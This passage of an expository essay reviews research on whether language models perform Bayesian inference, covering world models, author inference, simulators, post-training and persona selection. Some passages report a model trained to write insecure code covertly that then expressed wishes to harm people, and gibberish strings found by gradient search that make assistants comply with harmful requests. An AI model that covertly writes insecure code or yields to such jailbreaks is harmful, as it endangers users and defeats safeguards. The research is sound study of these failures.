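Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. The network trained on random games passed their tests, but for most pairs of openings that led to the same board, the one trained on championship games treated the two openings differently.

They also tested large language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. After a few clues, several seating arrangements may still be possible. If all arrangements were equally likely at the start, the posterior gives each remaining one the same probability. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled all the seats. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. GPT-4 is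 now an old model and had post-training, so this is weak evidence about current models or about next-token prediction alone. But the test could be used on any language model, because it doesn't require access to the activations.

### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting stars, rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values, and trained a transformer to predict the next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

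They then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Its predictions were poor, even for our own solar system. When a program searched for a formula to summarise the predicted forces, it found a different, absurd formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same program found Newton's law every time when it was given predictions from a simple method that received the true masses and distances.

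The task was hard because one can infer almost nothing about a planet's mass from its orbit. A light planet and a heavy one follow nearly the same path around a star, but the force on the heavy one is greater. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. They also ran a related test on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the network did no better.

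A more serious limitation is that fine-tuning changes the weights, so the experiment tests what the network learns next, which may differ from what it computes when it predicts an orbit. The same paper's Othello results depend heavily on the choice of test. One test measured whether a network learning a new task treats different move sequences alike when they lead to the same board. A transformer trained on next-token prediction scored 0.703, no better than an untrained one (0.708). But after fine-tuning to report which colour had more discs, the trained network was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%.

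Vafa and colleagues also found that networks tend to confuse boards that allow the same moves, and took this as a sign that the networks learn only enough about the board to predict the next token. Beckmann and colleagues found the same tendency in the Manhattan network, which encodes intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways. But that network also had an accurate map, and the tendency even helped, because a network that confuses two such intersections can still make a legal turn.

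Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to the rounding. Each of the 7,000 values was a separate token whose vector started out random, so the network had to learn from data which values were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly compute gravity. Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on unrounded coordinates with some noise added, and varied how many past positions the network could use.

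In a network given 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. In a network given two past positions, they recovered the force better than the shape, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. The first result resembles Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and the second resembles Newton's calculation of how gravity changes a planet's motion from moment to moment. These results come only from probes, and an R² of 0.9 is not low, so they don't prove that either network used one description and ignored the other.

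Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that Vafa and colleagues were looking for the wrong hidden quantity when they looked for force. The shape of the ellipse isn't given in the data, so a network that works it out from past positions and uses it to predict later ones is making an inference, even if it doesn't represent force. The training loss doesn't favour Newton's description over Kepler's. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the networks given more past positions had activations that fitted Kepler's description better, and they also made more accurate long-range predictions.

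## What a language model's predictions are about

A network trained on orbits only has to predict positions, so the only hidden quantities useful to it are those that determine positions. A base model has to predict text, most of which is written by people. What someone writes next depends on the subject, the genre, and what that person knows, wants and wrongly believes. If next-token training produces inference, some of it should therefore be about the writers as well as what they write about.

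### Predicting a false statement

Suppose that 90% of the people who write about capital cities know them well and 10% don't. After "The capital of Australia is", the well-informed writers put "Sydney" 1% of the time and the others put it 80% of the time. A base model that has fitted this text perfectly gives "Sydney" a probability of

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 8.9%.

Suppose the same text has already named Istanbul as the capital of Turkey, a mistake that 1% of well-informed writers and 70% of poorly informed writers make. This is evidence about the writer, though not about Australia, so Bayes' rule raises the probability that the writer is poorly informed from 10% to 89%. The forecast for "Sydney" then rises to 71%, assuming that the two mistakes are independent within each group.

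The 71% is the probability that this writer's next word is "Sydney", not the probability that Sydney is the capital. If "Canberra" is the only alternative, this forecast has an expected log loss of 0.60. A model that gave "Canberra" 99% because that is the correct answer would have an expected loss of 3.27. The best predictor still needs the facts to predict well-informed writers, but using them lowers its expected log loss only when the writer would use them too.

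### Inferring the author

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested this idea on an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, A, and others believe a different set, B. A third group believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author and consists of ten statements that the author believes. Andreas trained an LSTM on 10,000 articles without author labels.

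A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the time, which is probably about as good as possible. If each token is one statement, and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, one in 16 articles by the third group will begin with five statements from the same set. Nobody could distinguish these openings from a consistent author's, so the best possible accuracy is 97.9%. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for A articles, 89% of its output was consistent with an A author.

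Andreas argues that large language models sometimes do something similar with real authors, inferring rough and partial representations of their beliefs, desires and intentions. In one example, a version of GPT-3 continued a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted both would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat predicted the ball would land first, and that this was incorrect.

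Andreas also cites results from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer online is wrong. These results are stronger evidence than a pair of chosen examples. Models gave truthful answers about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor, and less than 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts included the facts needed for the test questions, so missing information can't explain all of the errors under the ordinary prompt, although 42% of answers were still wrong under the best one.

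Models of that period also produced text that no coherent author would write. In another of Andreas's examples, GPT-3 wrote about someone who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then wrote that she had always made it for them when they were a child.

### Simulators and role play

*Simulators* (janus, 2022), an influential online essay, distinguishes between a simulator and the characters it simulates, called simulacra. It compares GPT to the laws of physics, which govern how people and rocks move but have no goals. Similarly, a good predictor can continue the speech of a villain or a saint without sharing the aims of either. The essay describes GPT as optimised to be realistic rather than correct, so it may predict a false statement where a person would be likely to write one.

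The essay also argues that training on prediction alone doesn't push GPT to make text easier to predict, because during training the model only predicts existing text and never writes anything that could affect its loss. This argument doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for text it generated.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies a similar account to chatbots. It describes a chatbot as playing a role, starting with a distribution over characters that fit the prompt rather than one character chosen in advance. The conversation gradually narrows this distribution.

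Their main example is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then asks yes-or-no questions about it. Suppose four objects still fit all the answers when the user gives up, and the chatbot names one of them. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name another, which would make no sense if it had chosen an object at the start.

Bayesian inference about text explains this well. Someone reading a transcript of another person's game doesn't know the object either, and might give each of the four objects a probability of 25%. The model is in the same position as this reader, except that the program draws the player's answer from the model's forecast. But a system could also make up consistent answers without representing a distribution over objects. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether the network represents the possible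 characters.

Shanahan and colleagues also use role play to explain some false statements. A model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might confidently name France, the 2018 winners, as the current champions. They compare this to playing a knowledgeable person who is speaking in 2018. In their view, a base model can't lie or be honestly mistaken because it has no beliefs of its own, though the characters it plays appear to have them.

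### Finding a prompt through the posterior

If prompts work by shifting a posterior over possible sources, it should be possible to find a useful prompt by calculating its effect on that posterior. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, tried this with small transformers trained on artificial sequences. Their method has three steps:

1. Use predictive Monte Carlo with an empty prompt to estimate the network's implicit prior over sources.
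2. Work out how strongly each source tends to produce the desired kind of text.
3. Search for a prompt that shifts the posterior towards the sources that produce it most, without running the network again.

For example, suppose a network has learned to predict coins whose biases are all equally common, and someone wants a six-flip prompt that will be followed by about 75% heads. By the add-one rule, the predicted probability of heads after h heads in six flips is (h + 1) / 8, so the prompt should contain five heads and one tail. Baker and colleagues also searched for prompts that would lead to properly matched brackets, which is harder because the order of the tokens matters.

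They compared their method with a standard one that runs the network at every step and uses its gradients to improve the prompt. With prompts of six tokens, their method did much better on sequences where each token depends on the one before. One version found the best possible prompt for matched brackets in every run. With prompts of 50 tokens, the standard method did as well or better on brackets and was competitive or better on coin flips.

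The successes show that these networks follow the posterior closely enough that someone can use it to control them. But they were already likely to behave this way because their training data came from a known family of simple sources. Each source was a short list of probabilities, and nobody has a comparable description of every author a language model might imitate. The experiment therefore supports the idea but doesn't test it on the authors and characters that Andreas and Shanahan discuss.

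### The octopus and the missing world

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, though it has never seen the things the messages describe. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one islander. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help.

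Part of this argument follows from Bayes' rule. For any two possible worlds,

posterior odds = prior odds × p(text | world 1) / p(text | world 2).

If any given text is equally likely in both worlds, no amount of text changes the odds between them. For instance, the octopus might be unable to tell from the messages which of two colours the islanders call "red". But learning the answer wouldn't help it predict their messages, so it wouldn't lower its log loss.

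The bear is a different problem, because the right advice does affect what people write. The octopus has only the islanders' conversations to learn from, while a language model's training text includes accounts of animal attacks and instructions for making tools. A model could therefore give good advice about bears even if Bender and Koller are right that it has not learned what "bear" means. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which text can reveal. Andreas replied that a predictor can also infer writers' intentions from what they write.

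Circumstances that never make it into the text cause a more practical problem. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and doctors give a drug to 90% of those patients but only 10% of the others. The notes record the drug and the outcome, but not how ill the patient looked. The drug helps both groups:

| Patients | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 50% | 30% |
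| Mildly ill | 95% | 90% |
| Patients whose notes mention that treatment | 54.5% | 84% |
| Everyone, if all received that treatment | 72.5% | 60% |

A perfect predictor of the notes assigns recovery a probability of 54.5% after "received the drug" and 84% after "did not receive the drug". Both forecasts are right, because the doctor's choice is evidence about the illness. But anyone who chose a treatment by comparing them would withhold a drug that helps every kind of patient.

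The same mistake can happen when a model writes the notes itself. If it generates "received the drug" and then treats those words as a doctor's decision, it will infer a severe illness from its own output. Ortega and other DeepMind researchers described this problem in 2021. Other text can contain the missing information, such as reports of trials that assigned the drug at random. A model could use those reports to predict what a well-informed medical writer would recommend, and it is better to ask for that prediction than for the continuation of a hospital note.

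### Post-training replaces the forecast

Log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match those of the text. If people answer a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, the model does best by predicting A with 60% probability. If training then gives a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, the expected reward equals the probability of A, so the model does best by always answering A. Its probability of A is then 100%, which is no longer a forecast of what people write or of anything else.

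Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. With a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the new probabilities to the old ones, the best new probabilities are

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β).

If β is 0.5, the probability of A rises from 60% to 92%. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that this update has the form of Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and the reward term in place of the likelihood. But the reward represents what the developer wants, so the update is Bayesian only in form, and the new probabilities no longer have to match how often people write each answer.

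In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) measured the change in seven pairs of open models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. They treat human dialogue as a mixture over speakers' hidden states, such as emotions, beliefs and goals. A model that predicts this mixture well should assign real human replies about the same probability, on average, as its own.

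The base models came close to this. The instruction-tuned models gave their own replies very high probabilities and human replies much lower ones. Passing the test doesn't by itself show that a model predicts people well, because a model that gave every token the same probability would pass perfectly. The test is more convincing as evidence against the instruction-tuned models, which clearly fail it.

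### Assistants as selected characters

Post-training might still work partly by choosing among characters that the base model can already imitate. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, proposes that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with.

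Treating training as Bayesian inference about the Assistant's character helps explain why training on a narrow task can have broad effects. Researchers found that training a language model to write insecure code without telling the user could also make it express a wish to harm people. Suppose the Assistant has a 1% chance of being malicious, and malicious characters write insecure code unasked 50% of the time, compared with 1% for others. One example of unrequested insecure code raises the probability of malice to 34%. If the user asks for insecure code, both kinds of character might be equally likely to write it, in which case the probability stays at 1%. When researchers added such requests to the training prompts, the broader change did not occur.

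Experiments on activations also provide evidence. When Anthropic researchers pushed the activations of two open models away from a direction associated with the Assistant, the models made up other identities. Marks and colleagues report that the same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters.

Marks and colleagues discuss the stronger view that fine-tuning is roughly Bayesian conditioning, with the training examples as evidence about the kind of text the model is predicting. They consider this view somewhat too strong. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was to get a task it tends to prefer if a coin landed heads and a harmful task if it landed tails. The model then had to continue the user's message from just before the result. It assigned "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variations, the model consistently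 favoured the result that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

Post-training had therefore changed a forecast about a coin, even though the user was speaking, not the Assistant. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or that the model has come to expect stories to turn out as the Assistant would want. If the second explanation is right, the model is still making a kind of prediction, but about how a story will go rather than about an ordinary coin flip.

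Elsewhere the original forecasting ability seems to remain. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue formatting, it continued the text as a base model might, as if the request were part of a computer file.

Other behaviour fits a character less well. Gradient searches like the one Baker and colleagues used for comparison can find near-gibberish strings that make assistants comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues think these strings exploit faults in the network, and doubt that models treat them as evidence about the Assistant. Reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed systems, such as chess programs, with no human characters to imitate, so heavier post-training might make the persona account less accurate.

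### Probabilities as uncertainty

A base model's probabilities are most useful as a measure of uncertainty about how a text will continue. They also reflect uncertainty about a fact if the writer is likely to know it and there is only one natural way to state it. In free text, the probability may be divided among several wordings of the same fact, so a low probability for one wording doesn't necessarily mean uncertainty about the fact. A multiple-choice exam with an answer key comes close to meeting both conditions. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the base model's confidence on such questions closely matched its accuracy, and that post-training made the match worse. The only way to tell whether an assistant's probabilities are reliable for a particular task is to compare them with actual outcomes.

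Researchers also use language models in place of survey respondents. In *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, Madden (2025) warns against treating the models' answers as draws from a human population. Simulated answers often vary too little, and in some experiments they cluster closer to the correct answer than people's do. Given the martingale failures of earlier models, a simulated respondent's answers may also depend on how many other respondents came before.

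Madden also argues that language models don't update a posterior, since their weights stay fixed. This argument leaves out updating in the activations, but Madden's practical advice doesn't depend on it. Madden recommends generating each respondent separately, comparing the results with human data for every important subgroup, and using simulations mainly to supplement human surveys.

Kang and colleagues attribute much of the missing variety to post-training and recommend base models for simulating people. They report that base models predict human replies more accurately, though these models sometimes drift off topic. But even a perfect base model would give more weight to people who write more. Suppose 20% of a population writes 80% of the text, and 70% of these frequent writers support a policy, compared with 40% of everyone else. Then 46% of the population supports the policy, but supporters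 write about 64% of the text.

With 1,000 simulated answers, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 61% to 67% and miss the true figure, while 20 answers would give an interval from 43% to 85%, which includes it. Madden describes a method that uses human data to decide how many simulated answers to count, because a larger simulated sample narrows the interval without correcting the error.
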